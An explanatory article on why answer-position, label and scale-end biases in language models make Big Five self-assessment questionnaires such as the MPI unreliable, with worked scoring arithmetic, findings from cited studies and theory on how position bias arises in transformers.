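# Answer-position and label biases in language models, and why they make self-assessment tests unreliable

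## What a self-assessment test asks of a language model

A self-assessment test is a questionnaire in which respondents rate statements about themselves, such as "I worry about things". Psychologists use these tests to measure traits, which are stable dispositions such as talkativeness. Since about 2022, researchers have also given them to large language models and interpreted the scores as measures of the models' personality, values or attitudes. But a model usually has to reply by picking a lettered option from a list. The option's letter, its place in the list, or a tendency to favour one end of the scale can determine the model's choice regardless of the statement's content.

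The most popular of these tests measure the Big Five traits: openness (curiosity, a taste for new ideas), conscientiousness (care and hard work), extraversion (sociability), agreeableness (kindness, going along with others) and neuroticism (a readiness to feel worry, anger or sadness). Each trait is a continuous dimension. According to Noba's textbook chapter *Personality Traits*, where a person falls on one trait predicts very little about where they fall on the others.

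Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychometrics*, assume that language models acquire traits ("metaphorically speaking") from their training text, because that text carries the personalities and values of the people who wrote it. There are also practical reasons to test for traits, since developers deliberately shape a product's character and users form expectations about it. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, add safety assessment, where the concern is a propensity for risky or harmful choices, and research that uses models as stand-ins for human respondents. For a safety study, *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) gave models a 300-item personality inventory to check that their persona prompts had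 shifted the intended traits.

### From a statement to a score

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, built a widely reused test of this kind, the Machine Personality Inventory (MPI). They took its statements largely from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection. With the wording trimmed a little, one item reaches the model like this:

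```
Statement about you: "You feel comfortable around people."
How accurately does it describe you? Choose one option.

(A) Very accurate
(B) Moderately accurate
(C) Neither
(D) Moderately inaccurate
(E) Very inaccurate

Answer:
```

The text ends with "Answer:" so that the model can continue it. The instructions on IPIP's 50-item form give human respondents more guidance, asking them to describe themselves as they are now, not as they wish to be, and to compare themselves with others of the same sex and roughly the same age. The MPI item omits that comparison, so it gives no standard for what "moderately accurate" would mean for a language model.

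The five options form a Likert scale, an ordered set of answers that the scorer turns into numbers, here from 5 for "very accurate" down to 1 for "very inaccurate". On a forward-keyed item, agreement raises the trait score, so the scorer keeps the number. On a reverse-keyed item, agreement lowers the trait score, so the scorer changes an answer *x* to 6 − *x*. A 5 becomes a 1, a 4 becomes a 2, and a 3 stays a 3.

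*Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (Song, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the scoring rule with two openness items. Answering "very accurate" to "You love to daydream", which is forward-keyed, scores 5. The same answer to "You dislike changes", which is reverse-keyed, scores 6 − 5 = 1.

Agreeing with a reverse-keyed item counts against the trait being measured, but the item need not contain a negation. In the MPI, for example, "Let things proceed at their own pace" counts against extraversion. Tests mix reverse-keyed and forward-keyed items so that a respondent who agrees with everything contradicts itself.

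The trait score in the MPI is the mean of the item scores:

score = (1/*N*) × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ), where *N* is the number of items for that trait, and *s* is *x* on a forward-keyed item and 6 − *x* on a reverse-keyed one.

Here is the calculation for four real extraversion items with invented answers.

| Statement | Key | Answer | *x* | Item score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel comfortable around people | forward | (B) Moderately accurate | 4 | 4 |
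| Make friends easily | forward | (A) Very accurate | 5 | 5 |
| Prefer to be alone | reverse | (D) Moderately inaccurate | 2 | 4 |
| Let things proceed at their own pace | reverse | (C) Neither | 3 | 3 |

The item scores add up to 16, and the mean is 4. IPIP's scoring instructions use only the sum, which gives the same information if the scales have the same number of items. A researcher would interpret the 4 by comparing it with human data. Jiang and colleagues calculated an average extraversion score of 3.41 from 619,150 human responses. Real tests are much longer. The MPI comes in versions of 120 and about 1,000 items, and the IPIP-NEO, the inventory in the Fitz study, has 60 items for each trait.

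### How a letter becomes an answer

A language model takes in text and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. When the text ends with "Answer:", the researcher looks only at the probabilities of the tokens "A" to "E".

Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.34, "B" 0.31, "C" 0.08, "D" 0.12 and "E" 0.05, with the remaining 0.10 spread over everything else. Under first-token reading, the most probable label counts as the answer. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) writes the rule for four-option questions as an argmax, and with five options it is

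answer = the label *ℓ* among A, B, C, D, E with the highest *p*(*ℓ* | prompt).

The invented model has therefore answered "very accurate", which scores 5 on a forward-keyed item. The score does not show the near-tie with "B". A shift of a few hundredths towards one letter, for reasons unrelated to feeling comfortable around people, is enough to change the result.

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) used a similar method, ranking the response options by their log probabilities as continuations of the prompt. Other researchers let the model write out a reply, or score the wording of each option instead of its letter, and the choice of method can change the answer.

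All of this assumes that the model links "A" to "very accurate" as firmly as a human reader does. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) named the ability to tie an option's label to its text "symbol binding". When they gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a question with the options listed as pizza, lollipop and French beans, it gave its highest probability to "A", which meant pizza. When they reversed the list, GPT-3 still gave its highest probability to "A", so its answer, read literally, had changed from pizza to French beans.

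To compare models, Robinson and colleagues presented each question with its options in every possible order and measured how often a model chose its most frequent answer text. Four options can be arranged in 24 ways, and each text is labelled "A" in six of them. A model that always outputs "A" therefore picks each text six times and scores 6/24, or 25%, the lowest possible result. A model that always picks the same text scores 100%, even if that text is wrong, because the score measures only consistency. On 100 science questions, GPT-2 scored close to 25%. GPT-3 did better, but was only about half as consistent as the two best models.

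The two leading models both started as GPT-3, a base model, which means its developers trained it only to predict the next token in a large body of text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has been further trained to carry out requests, often guided by people's ratings of its outputs. The largest InstructGPT model, one of the two leaders, was instruction-tuned. The other, Codex, was further trained on computer code, which Robinson and colleagues think may help because lists and dictionaries in code depend on the same link between a symbol and its content. Instruction tuning did not guarantee a high score, since a smaller InstructGPT model still scored near the minimum.

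Results on self-assessment tests depend a good deal on the kind of model tested. Song and colleagues tested base models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, while Meyer and colleagues tested 56 instruction-tuned models, including commercial systems current in spring 2026. A failure in the older base models is not by itself evidence about the newer ones. Model size also matters. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), whose tests include GPT-5.2, reports that larger models show considerably less bias on multiple-choice questions with known answers.

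In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) could decode the position of the chosen text from a model's internal states right after the last option, but could decode the letter only later, close to output. Their experiments support a two-stage account in which the model first selects a text and then matches it to its letter. If that is right, a multiple-choice answer can go wrong at either stage, and the letter alone does not show which stage failed.

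On an exam, a model that knows corn is yellow but outputs the letter for "blue" loses marks. A self-assessment test has no answer key to reveal this kind of mistake. Both "very accurate" and "very inaccurate" are acceptable replies to "You feel comfortable around people", so a binding failure, in which the model outputs the wrong letter for its answer, counts toward the trait score as if it were a self-description.

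### Three preferences, one answer sheet

Imagine three respondents who pay no attention to the statements.

Ada always chooses the letter A. She has a label preference, a tendency to choose an option because of its letter or number. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) call this token bias and describe it as extra probability that a model assigns to certain label tokens before taking any content into account.

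Finn always chooses the first option. He has a position preference, a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list. Someone with a different position preference might always choose the last option, or the second.

Yara always agrees. She has a scale-end preference, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the item says. A preference for agreement is called acquiescence, and it has long been known from research on human respondents. A scale-end preference can also favour disagreement.

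On the MPI form, "very accurate" is option A, the first option listed and the agreeing end of the scale. A respondent who always picks A, one who always picks the first option and one who always agrees would therefore give identical answers. How much their answers would differ on another form depends on its layout. *RealBehavior* (2023) used nearly the same item but reversed the scale, so (A) is "very inaccurate" and (E) is "very accurate".

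| Respondent | Habit | Choice on the MPI form | Choice on the *RealBehavior* form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | the letter A | (A) Very accurate | (A) Very inaccurate |
| Finn | the first option | (A) Very accurate | (A) Very inaccurate |
| Yara | agreement | (A) Very accurate | (E) Very accurate |

Reversing the scale exposes Yara but cannot distinguish Ada from Finn while the letters stay in their usual order, because A is then always the first line. The same problem comes up with real models. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that moved the correct answer through all four positions in an exam question. Some models were biased against D, but the design could not show whether the bias was against the letter or the last position. The combined effect of letter and position preferences on the labels a model picks is called selection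 bias. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, it is still disputed which preference has the larger effect.

The literature does not always separate these terms cleanly either. Meyer and colleagues use "directional response bias" for a lean towards one end of the scale or towards one labelled option, so their term covers some of what Ada does as well as what Yara does.

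Most models are milder versions of these three cases. Zheng and colleagues gave Meta's llama-30B, a base model, 1,000 exam questions whose correct answers they had spread evenly over the four letters. It picked A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, which is a clear preference but far from a constant answer. However, five of the 56 instruction-tuned models in the Meyer study did give the same numerical answer to all 300 items of a personality inventory. Even then, the trait scores may not look odd, because a constant "very accurate" earns 5 on every forward-keyed item and 1 on every reverse-keyed one, and these can average out close to an ordinary person's score.

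## How one repeated answer can look like a personality

A model that answers "very accurate" to every item describes itself as both hard-working and rule-breaking. This contradiction is visible in the individual answers but not in the trait scores. In 2023, Song and colleagues examined both the answers and the scores of base models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, using the long, 989-item version of the MPI. Several models gave the same answer to almost every item, yet got trait scores that would look plausible for a person. The main results cover five models, and an appendix adds ten smaller ones.

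### With letters and without

The researchers gave each model the test in two formats. In one, the options had letters, and the researchers took the most probable letter as the answer. In the other, they dropped the letters and compared how probable each option's wording was as a continuation of the prompt. They adjusted for length, because "neither accurate nor inaccurate" would otherwise get a lower probability just because it has more tokens.

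For each model and format, they tried 36 versions of the prompt on a sample of 50 items and kept the one with the highest mutual information between statement and answer. Mutual information is zero when the answer probabilities are the same for every statement, so this procedure favoured prompts in which the statement affected the answer. Careless prompt wording is therefore not a good explanation for the results.

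The researchers then checked option-order symmetry, which means that the chosen answer stays the same when the options appear in a different order. Someone who finds "You worry about things" very accurate should choose "very accurate" whether it is at the top or the bottom of the list. Song and colleagues cite studies in which people gave similar answers when the scale was reversed, and they argue that a model's answers must also pass this test before anyone interprets them as a personality. In the lettered format, the letters (A) to (E) stayed in place while the option texts moved, so (A) became "very inaccurate" when the list was reversed.

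With letters, all five models failed. The table gives each model's most frequent answer and its share of the 989 items.

| Model | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | (A) Very accurate, 73.91% | (C) Neither, 88.17% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | (D) Moderately inaccurate, 79.47% | (A) Very inaccurate, 83.92% |
| OPT-13B | (A) Very accurate, 87.46% | (A) Very inaccurate, 98.58% |
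| GPT-NeoX-20B | (A) Very accurate, 98.89% | (A) Very inaccurate, 100% |
| OPT-30B | (D) Moderately inaccurate, 93.12% | (D) Moderately accurate, 100% |

OPT-13B and GPT-NeoX-20B kept choosing (A) and OPT-30B kept choosing (D), so their answers moved to the other side of the scale when the texts swapped places. As with Ada and Finn, these results do not distinguish a preference for the letter from a preference for the line. For GPT2-XL and GPT-Neo-2.7B, the most common letter also changed, which a fixed preference for one letter or one line cannot explain.

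The trait scores changed with the answers. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 3.60 on neuroticism with the original list and 2.38 with the reversed one. The human average is 2.80, so a researcher would have described the model as anxious based on the first score and calm based on the second.

The small OPT-125M is the clearest case because it gave the same answer to all 989 items in each ordering of the answer options. It answered "very accurate" with the original list, "very inaccurate" with the reversed list, and "moderately accurate" with a shuffled list that began with that option. Its neuroticism scores were 3.62, 2.38 and 3.31, respectively, and the statements had no effect on these scores.

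With the letters removed, each of the five main models gave practically the same answers in both orders and in three shuffled orders, but it did so by giving all or nearly all items the same answer. GPT2-XL, GPT-Neo-2.7B, OPT-13B and OPT-30B answered "very accurate" to every item, so their scores were identical: 3.38 for openness, 3.10 for conscientiousness, 3.28 for extraversion, 2.92 for agreeableness and 3.62 for neuroticism. GPT-NeoX-20B answered "very inaccurate" to all but two items in the original order and to every item in the reversed order. Its neuroticism score in the original order fell from 3.60 with letters to 2.38 without them.

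A few of the smaller models were less regular. OPT-125M, for example, chose "very accurate" for 99.70% of items with the original unlettered list but only 68.45% with the reversed one.

Neither position bias nor label bias can explain the four identical profiles, because "very accurate" came first in one list and last in another, and the options had no labels. The pattern looks like a scale-end preference, but "very accurate" may also be a more probable phrase than the other options, regardless of its meaning.

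### The arithmetic of a constant answer

The five shared scores follow from the scoring key. Suppose that a share *p* of a trait's items is forward-keyed. A constant 5 turns into a 1 on the rest, so

mean = 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*.

The standard deviation, σ, measures how widely the item scores spread around their mean. Here the scores take only two values, 4 points apart, which gives

σ = 4√(*p*(1 − *p*)).

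For openness, the mean of 3.38 implies that the proportion of forward-keyed items is *p* = (3.38 − 1)/4 = 0.595. The standard deviation should then be 4√(0.595 × 0.405), or about 1.96. Song and colleagues report 1.97. The small gap fits a common variant of the formula that divides by the number of items minus one, which would raise the result just enough to round to 1.97 with roughly 200 items per trait.

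For any constant answer *x*, the formulas become

mean = 3 + (2*p* − 1)(*x* − 3) and σ = 2|*x* − 3|√(*p*(1 − *p*)).

The table applies them to all five traits, using the value of *p* implied by the four identical profiles. Standard deviations are in brackets. The human column, which Song and colleagues print beside their results, comes from a 120-item inventory, so the comparison is only rough.

| Trait | *p* | Always "very accurate" | Always "moderately inaccurate" | Human average |
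|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.595 | 3.38 (1.96) | 2.81 (0.98) | 3.44 (1.13) |
| Conscientiousness | 0.525 | 3.10 (2.00) | 2.95 (1.00) | 3.60 (0.98) |
| Extraversion | 0.570 | 3.28 (1.98) | 2.86 (0.99) | 3.41 (1.07) |
| Agreeableness | 0.480 | 2.92 (2.00) | 3.04 (1.00) | 3.66 (1.04) |
| Neuroticism | 0.655 | 3.62 (1.90) | 2.69 (0.95) | 2.80 (1.06) |

The means for "very accurate" must match the published ones, because *p* comes from them. The standard deviations are a real check, and they agree with the published values to within 0.01. The "moderately inaccurate" column can also be checked, because OPT-125M gave that answer to every item with one of the shuffled lists. Its five published means and standard deviations match those in the table exactly.

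The scores therefore reflect the questionnaire's scoring key, and anyone who has the key can calculate them without running a model. The four identical models scored high on neuroticism only because about two-thirds of the neuroticism items are forward-keyed.

These scores look human because a constant answer on a roughly balanced scale always scores near 3, and so does the average person. The resemblance is loose, since a constant "very accurate" comes within 0.06 of the human mean for openness but misses agreeableness by 0.74 and neuroticism by 0.82. But plenty of people differ from the average by that much, so the means alone would not be enough to tell that the answers came from a model.

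### When the spread looks human too

The standard deviation is more revealing than the mean when a model always answers "very accurate", because it is then near 2, about twice the human figure. When Jiang and colleagues introduced the MPI, they argued that a mean score cannot establish that a model has a personality, and that its item scores within a trait should also be about as consistent as an average person's. They noted that a model that always picks (A) would fail because its scores would be a mixture of 5s and 1s.

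But their check misses a model that always picks (B) or always picks (D). Its item scores are all 4s and 2s, and this 2-point gap halves the standard deviation to about 1. This does not depend on the particular items in the MPI, since a constant moderate answer gives a standard deviation between 0.92 and 1 for any *p* between 0.3 and 0.7. OPT-30B behaved this way with the reversed lettered list. It answered "moderately accurate" 989 times, and its standard deviations of 0.95 to 1.00 are all within 0.1 of the human values that Jiang and colleagues report. They also require a mean well away from 3 before they call a personality evident, so they would probably have taken OPT-30B for a rather bland respondent instead of concluding that the test had failed.

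Their own results seem to include a model that gave the same answer to every item. BART, an older language model that they used as a classifier, has the same five means on the long MPI as the four identical models: 3.38, 3.10, 3.28, 2.92 and 3.62. Its standard deviations are as large as those means allow, which is possible only if every item score was a 1 or a 5. BART probably answered "very accurate" throughout.

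BART's scores on the 120-item version fit the same pattern. It scored 4.00 for extraversion there, against 3.28 on the long version. If BART gave one answer to everything, the difference comes entirely from the scoring key, because 75% of the extraversion items would be forward-keyed in the short version and 57% in the long one. Two instruction-tuned models, GPT-3.5 and Alpaca 7B, also scored exactly 4.00 for extraversion on the short version. Jiang and colleagues did not count BART as having a stable personality, so their check worked in this case, but only because BART's constant answer was an extreme one.

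The same arithmetic can also rule out a repeated answer. Jiang and colleagues concluded that Alpaca 7B was about as consistent as a person, with standard deviations of 0.87 to 1.08. Always giving a moderate answer would produce standard deviations in that range, so it is reasonable to suspect that Alpaca did so. With the key implied by BART's scores, however, always answering "moderately accurate" would give means of 3.00, 2.92, 3.50, 2.58 and 3.42 on the short version. Alpaca's means were 3.58, 3.75, 4.00, 3.50 and 2.75, which differ by 0.5 to 0.9 points on every trait. Alpaca was therefore not repeating that answer, although a milder lean towards one side of the scale could still have affected its scores.

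Song and colleagues write that their finding invalidates earlier claims to have identified machine personality by matching human scores. They seem right about the method, since a model that gives the same answer every time can match human means and standard deviations, which makes such a match weak evidence of personality. But the finding does not show that every model with human-looking scores was answering this way. Jiang and colleagues also had other evidence, such as GPT-3.5's explanations of its choices.

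### Leaving the statement blank

Removing the statement is a more direct way to test whether it affects the answer. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) introduced this idea in *Calibrate Before Use* for tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. They replaced the review with "N/A", which should make the two answers equally likely. In their example, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, so the rest of the prompt was already biasing the answer.

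Song and colleagues adapted this to the personality test by replacing the statement with an empty string, which left the model with nothing to rate. They report that each model's answer to this content-free prompt was also the one it favoured when the statements were present. They conclude that the prompt fixes the response in advance and that the models cannot take the statement's meaning into account.

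This fits the data well for the unlettered format, at least for the final answers, but it is too strong for the lettered format. GPT2-XL favoured "very accurate", yet it gave another answer to about a quarter of the items, so something about those statements changed its choice. Evidence of bias comes from finding that the answers match the blank prompt's answer across hundreds of items, including items that contradict each other. A match on one item is not enough, because a respondent can sincerely give the answer that the blank prompt also produces.

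Even a model that always gives the same answer may be reacting to the statement below the surface. Only the most probable option counts, so the probabilities can shift from item to item without changing the result. Song and colleagues tried to bring out these shifts by dividing each option's probability by its probability under the content-free prompt:

adjusted score of an option = *p*(option | statement) / *p*(option | blank).

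The option with the highest adjusted score becomes the answer. Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Option | Blank | With statement | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very accurate | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Moderately accurate | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Moderately inaccurate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Very inaccurate | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.50 |

Before the adjustment, the answer is "very accurate" by a wide margin. Afterwards it is "very inaccurate", because that option gained the most relative to where it started. The method is meant to do this, but it is risky because a shift of only 0.05 reversed the answer, and a shift that small might reflect the statement's meaning or just incidental details of its wording.

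After this rescaling, the unlettered answers became much more varied. OPT-30B, which had answered "very accurate" to everything, now chose "very inaccurate" for 55.81% of items and "neither" for 32.86%. But the answers again depended on the order of the options. With the list reversed, "very inaccurate" fell to 31.85% and "neither" rose to 41.76%. The model's extraversion score fell from 3.36 to 3.01.

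A model's trait scores can stay nearly the same even when many of its answers change. After rescaling, OPT-13B's extraversion scores in the two orders were 3.02 and 3.07. Yet across the whole test, "moderately accurate" fell from 69.57% of its answers to 23.05%, while "neither" rose from 7.58% to 57.53%, so at least about half the items must have received a different answer. Such changes can cancel out in the mean because forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items pull it in opposite directions. A researcher testing for symmetry should therefore compare the answers item by item rather than rely on the trait means.

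Rescaling removed the constant answer but did not reveal a stable one, because the answers still depended on the order of the list. Other forms of calibration, as such corrections are called, may work better.

### Necessary, but not enough

Song and colleagues propose option-order symmetry as a necessary condition for a reliable test. If a stable disposition determines the answer, reordering the options should not change it. When a model fails this condition, the layout is affecting its scores, and nobody should interpret them as they stand.

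A model that fails may still have a disposition. Even when the statement has narrowed the choice to two options, a slight bias towards one letter can decide a near-tie between them. Song and colleagues conclude that this kind of test cannot reliably measure a model's personality, but they do not rule out that the models have a consistent one.

It is less clear how strictly to apply the condition. As defined, it requires identical answers, but the human research they cite suggests only that answers will be similar. They do not say how many changed answers would be acceptable. This hardly matters for their lettered results, because most answers changed, but a model that changed 5% of its answers would be harder to judge.

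Passing the order check proves little on its own. The four models that always answered "very accurate" passed it because they gave the same answer to every statement, and a researcher who had run only that check would have accepted their scores. The answers must also change when the statement changes, and in a direction that makes sense. For example, a model that agrees it makes friends easily should tend to disagree that it prefers to be alone.

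The size of the effect in this study applies to models of its time, since even the largest of these base models is small and old by present standards. A follow-up, *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023), tested ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2 and again found that scores depended on the order of the options. It also found that three prompts with the same meaning led to very different scores, with statistically significant differences for all traits in a large majority of cases.

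Giving the same answer to every item has become less common, but five respondents in the 2026 sample of Meyer and colleagues still did it. The arithmetic applies to them as it did to GPT-2, because it uses nothing from the model except the answer *x*. Anyone who runs a self-assessment test can calculate in advance how each of the five possible constant answers would score on every trait, and compare a model's profile with those scores before interpreting it.

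## Where position and label preferences come from

Researchers have proposed several causes for these preferences, from the network's design to its training. The mathematical results are the most certain, but they are only indirectly about how a model picks an option. The explanations closest to multiple choice rest on measurements, and often on a guess about how one measured property leads to another.

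### Why early and late tokens count for more

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, an attention step updates every token's internal representation with a weighted mix of token representations. A causal mask limits this mix to the token itself and the tokens before it. The model predicts the answer letter from the last token of the prompt, here the colon after "Answer", so the prediction depends on how strongly each earlier token can affect that one.

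The mask favours early tokens. In a sequence of five, the fifth token can draw on the first directly. It can also draw on the second, third and fourth, which have already absorbed something of the first. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, counted these routes. In a network with *L* layers, the number of routes from a token *d* places back is

routes = (*L* − 1 + *d*)! / ((*L* − 1)! × *d*!).

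With one layer, every token has a single route to the last token. With three layers, a token four places back has 15 routes, and with ten layers it has 715, while the last token still has only one route to itself. Each route has a weight, so the number of routes alone doesn't determine a token's influence. But Wu and colleagues also proved that in a network made only of attention steps, with limits on the size of its weights, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100% as layers are added, regardless of the text.

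Two kinds of positional encoding, which give the model information about where tokens are, work against this by reducing attention to distant tokens. The first, a decay mask, subtracts a fixed amount *m* from the attention score for every token of distance. In a single layer, influence then falls steadily with distance, but Wu and colleagues found that over *t* layers it peaks about *t*/(*e*^*m* − 1) tokens back. With *m* = 0.8, the value in their experiments, the peak is about 8 tokens back for *t* = 10 and 24 for *t* = 30. The second, rotary encoding, which the Qwen models use, has a similar but weaker effect.

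The other counterweight is residual connections, which carry each token's representation past the attention step and add the step's output to it, so the last token keeps much of its own content. Wu and colleagues' theorem predicts that the first token has all the influence, but it leaves out residual connections, which helps explain why real models do not behave this way.

Two theory papers from 2026 add residual connections back into the analysis. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) starts from a simple case in which each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, roughly as an untrained network does. This table applies Chowdhury's model to five tokens and gives each token's share of the influence on the last one. The final column weights the residual connection and the attention step equally.

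| Token | One layer, attention only | Two layers, attention only | Two layers, with residual connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 45.7% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 25.7% | 16.4% |
| 3 | 20.0% | 15.7% | 13.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 9.0% | 12.3% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 4.0% | 36.0% |

Attention alone concentrates influence on the first token. With residual connections, influence plotted by position forms a lopsided U, high at both ends. This resembles the well-known "lost in the middle" finding that models use information in the middle of a long text less well than information at its start or end.

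Chowdhury found the same U-shaped curve in a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights, and it looked almost identical with and without rotary encoding. The curve was still present in the trained version, where the ratio between the highest and lowest influence was about 1,000, up from about 100.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved more generally that, under a regularity condition their models nearly satisfy, the causal mask moves influence towards the start of the text, while stronger residual connections and encodings that favour nearby tokens move it towards the end. They compared the theory with ten trained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters, measuring how much a small change to each input token altered the model's prediction. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the whole length of the text, the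 attention-only theory differed from the measured influence profile by 0.62 on average, and their theory differed by 0.09.

That is a good fit, but Herasimchyk and colleagues took the strength of the residual connections from the trained models. Chowdhury objects that this makes it hard to separate the architecture's effect from what the models learned. His own result is better evidence of the architecture's effect because it comes from untrained networks.

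### Five options a few tokens apart

The personality item from the MPI is about 60 tokens, and the options take up about half of it. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured texts of 256 and 2,048 tokens, and Chowdhury measured texts of 2,048 tokens, so their findings may not apply to five short answer options.

The effect could still occur over such a short distance. In the simple model above, a token's influence depends mainly on its relative place in the text, and five tokens were enough to produce a U shape. Chowdhury calls the pattern "scale-free" and reports smaller U shapes inside 300-token chunks of a longer text.

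Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to choosing from a list. They trained small networks to read eight items with their labels and give the label of the item that matched a query. In training, the matching item was equally likely to appear at any position in the list. For the test, they put identical items in two positions, counted only one as correct, and then swapped which one counted. The networks did better when the correct item was the earlier one, and adding layers strengthened this bias. However, the items were vectors of random numbers, and the networks had only attention layers and a small classifier, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur in a short list but not how large it is in a language model.

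The harder problem is that an option's text can influence the answer without making the model prefer that option. A token has influence if changing it changes the output. Suppose the words "very accurate" on the first line affect the answer more than any other option text. They might either raise or lower the probability of "A". None of these three papers tests multiple-choice answers, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave even the link between their U shape and poor retrieval from long texts to future work.

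The MPI prompt opens with "Statement about you" and ends with "Answer:", so the first option is not the first token, and all the options lie between the two ends of the U. The mask applies to every letter in the same way, so it could produce a preference for an early line, but not a preference for "A" that persists when "A" moves down the list.

The position bias a network learns can depend on where correct answers appear in its training data, which may be the most useful finding for questionnaires. Wu and colleagues trained small networks on lists whose correct item was always first or last, and those with positional encodings learned to favour both ends. When the correct item was always in the middle, they learned to favour the middle. Networks with a causal mask but no positional encodings showed only a bias towards the start. Modern language models have both components, so they could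 presumably learn whatever position patterns their training text contains.

### Habits from the training text

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues described three biases in GPT-3. Their prompts contained a few solved examples before the question. GPT-3 favoured answers that were frequent among the examples (majority-label bias), answers that came near the end of the prompt (recency bias) and words common in its training text (common-token bias).

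A typical self-assessment prompt has no solved examples, so majority-label bias has little chance to arise. But if a researcher asks all the items in one conversation and leaves the earlier answers in view, those answers serve as examples, and a run of "B" answers could make the model more likely to answer "B" again.

Recency does not fit the results for the base models that Song and colleagues tested. In a prompt with a single item, each letter appears once as a label, so recency should favour (E), which is closest to the end. But (E) was not the most frequent answer of any of the five main models in either the original or the reversed order.

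Common-token bias is a more promising explanation for label preference. "A" is probably more common in training text than later letters, because it is also an English word and because a list with only two or three options has an "A" but no "E". The same effect might explain the constant "very accurate" answers in Song and colleagues' unlettered format. These are guesses, though, and Zhao and colleagues tested answers that were words, such as "Positive", rather than option letters. If token frequency caused the preference, models trained on the same text should favour the same letter, but they do not always do so.

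### A weak link between letter and text

Robinson and colleagues found that symbol binding was weak in some models, and later work has looked for it inside the network.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* used activation patching, in which researchers copy internal states from a run on one prompt into a run on another and check whether the answer changes. The choice of letter depended on the attention steps in a few middle layers. In later layers, a few attention heads, the units within an attention step, raised the probability of that letter. This fits the two-stage account of Wong and colleagues.

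Suppose that "A" starts half a point ahead of the other letters in the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. If the binding step adds two points to the letter of the selected text, that letter scores highest. If it adds only 0.2, "A" scores highest whatever text the model selected. Weak binding can therefore explain why a letter preference determines the answer, but not why the preference is for "A" rather than "D".

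The same reasoning suggests that a self-assessment test might reveal a position or label preference that doesn't show up on an exam. A model that knows the answer to an exam question has a strong signal for that answer. If it has no definite answer to "You let things proceed at their own pace", the signal is weak even with perfect binding, and a small preference for one position or label can determine its choice. This is an inference, because the experiments in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* used questions with a correct answer.

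### What later training may add

Developers often turn a base model into an assistant using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a separate reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers from a certain place in a list, the assistant might learn to choose answers from that place.

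Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for position bias, including the top-ranked model on a leading benchmark. They used four-option questions on mathematics and general knowledge, moved the correct answer through positions A to D, and recorded how often each model gave it the highest score. An unbiased model would be equally accurate in all four positions. The standard deviation of accuracy across positions ranged from 0.8 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model and question set. The oldest model, built on DeBERTa, strongly favoured the last option, while the four newer ones favoured the first option over the last.

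The letters were only part of the cause. Fein and colleagues also listed the options in an ordinary sentence, without labels, and compared accuracy when the correct option came first with accuracy when it came last. For the model that led the benchmark, the gap was 24.3 points on school mathematics and zero on a mixed set of reasoning tasks. The size of the bias on one kind of question is evidently a poor guide to its size on another, and none of these questions asked the models to describe themselves.

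Some of the reward models represent position quite simply. Fein and colleagues identified directions in a model's internal state that correspond to the position of the selected answer, and subtracted them. This cut the DeBERTa model's deviation on multiple-choice mathematics from 27.7 points to 4.3. The deviation of a small model built on Qwen3 fell only from 17.2 to 16.0, so either its bias has a more complicated form or the method missed it.

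Fein and colleagues did not examine whether assistants pick up these biases during RLHF. Reward models may themselves get some of their bias from the language models they are built from, which could already have a position preference. Three of the five reward models came from the same training pipeline applied to different starting models. Their deviations on the mathematics questions were 17.2, 7.8 and 7.6 points, so the pipeline alone evidently does not determine how large the bias is.

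Position and label preferences may also come from questions written by language models. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) asked ten language models to write four-option questions about school subjects and news articles, and recorded where each model put the correct answer. Llama models often put it at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Almost all of the ten models put it at D too rarely. When the researchers removed the letters, the correct answer came first even more often, so the letters seem to have reduced a preference for the first position.

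The skew begins before the model writes any options. Tang and colleagues could predict where the correct answer would go, with better-than-chance accuracy, from the model's internal state while it was still writing the question. By changing that state in a small Llama model, they moved the correct answer from A to B in up to about 22% of cases.

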